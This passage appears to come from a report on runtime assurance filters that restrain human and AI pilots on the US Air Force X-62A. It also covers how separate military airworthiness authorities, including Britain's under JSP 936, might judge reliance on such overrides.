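The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in testing more visibly than the Navy, mainly on the X-62A. A filter had already restrained human pilots on that aircraft, and in July 2025 the Air Force's Test Pilot School and the company 3Laws Robotics began extending it to AI pilots. Aerospace America reported that the first phase connected the filter to an AI pilot in simulation, in preparation for flight tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory has also paid for a study of how officials might license autonomous aircraft, including the role of simulation. This research and testing shows interest in the method but does not commit the service's airworthiness officials to a position.

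The Pentagon's test manuals apply to the Army, Navy and Air Force, but each service has its own airworthiness policy. Britain's Ministry of Defence has separate rules for military AI in JSP 936. The naval proposal and the Pentagon's test documents do not show what those policies allow, and the authorities applying them could judge the argument differently. A programme that wanted to rely on an override to justify a cruder training simulator would have to make its case to each authority under that authority's rules.
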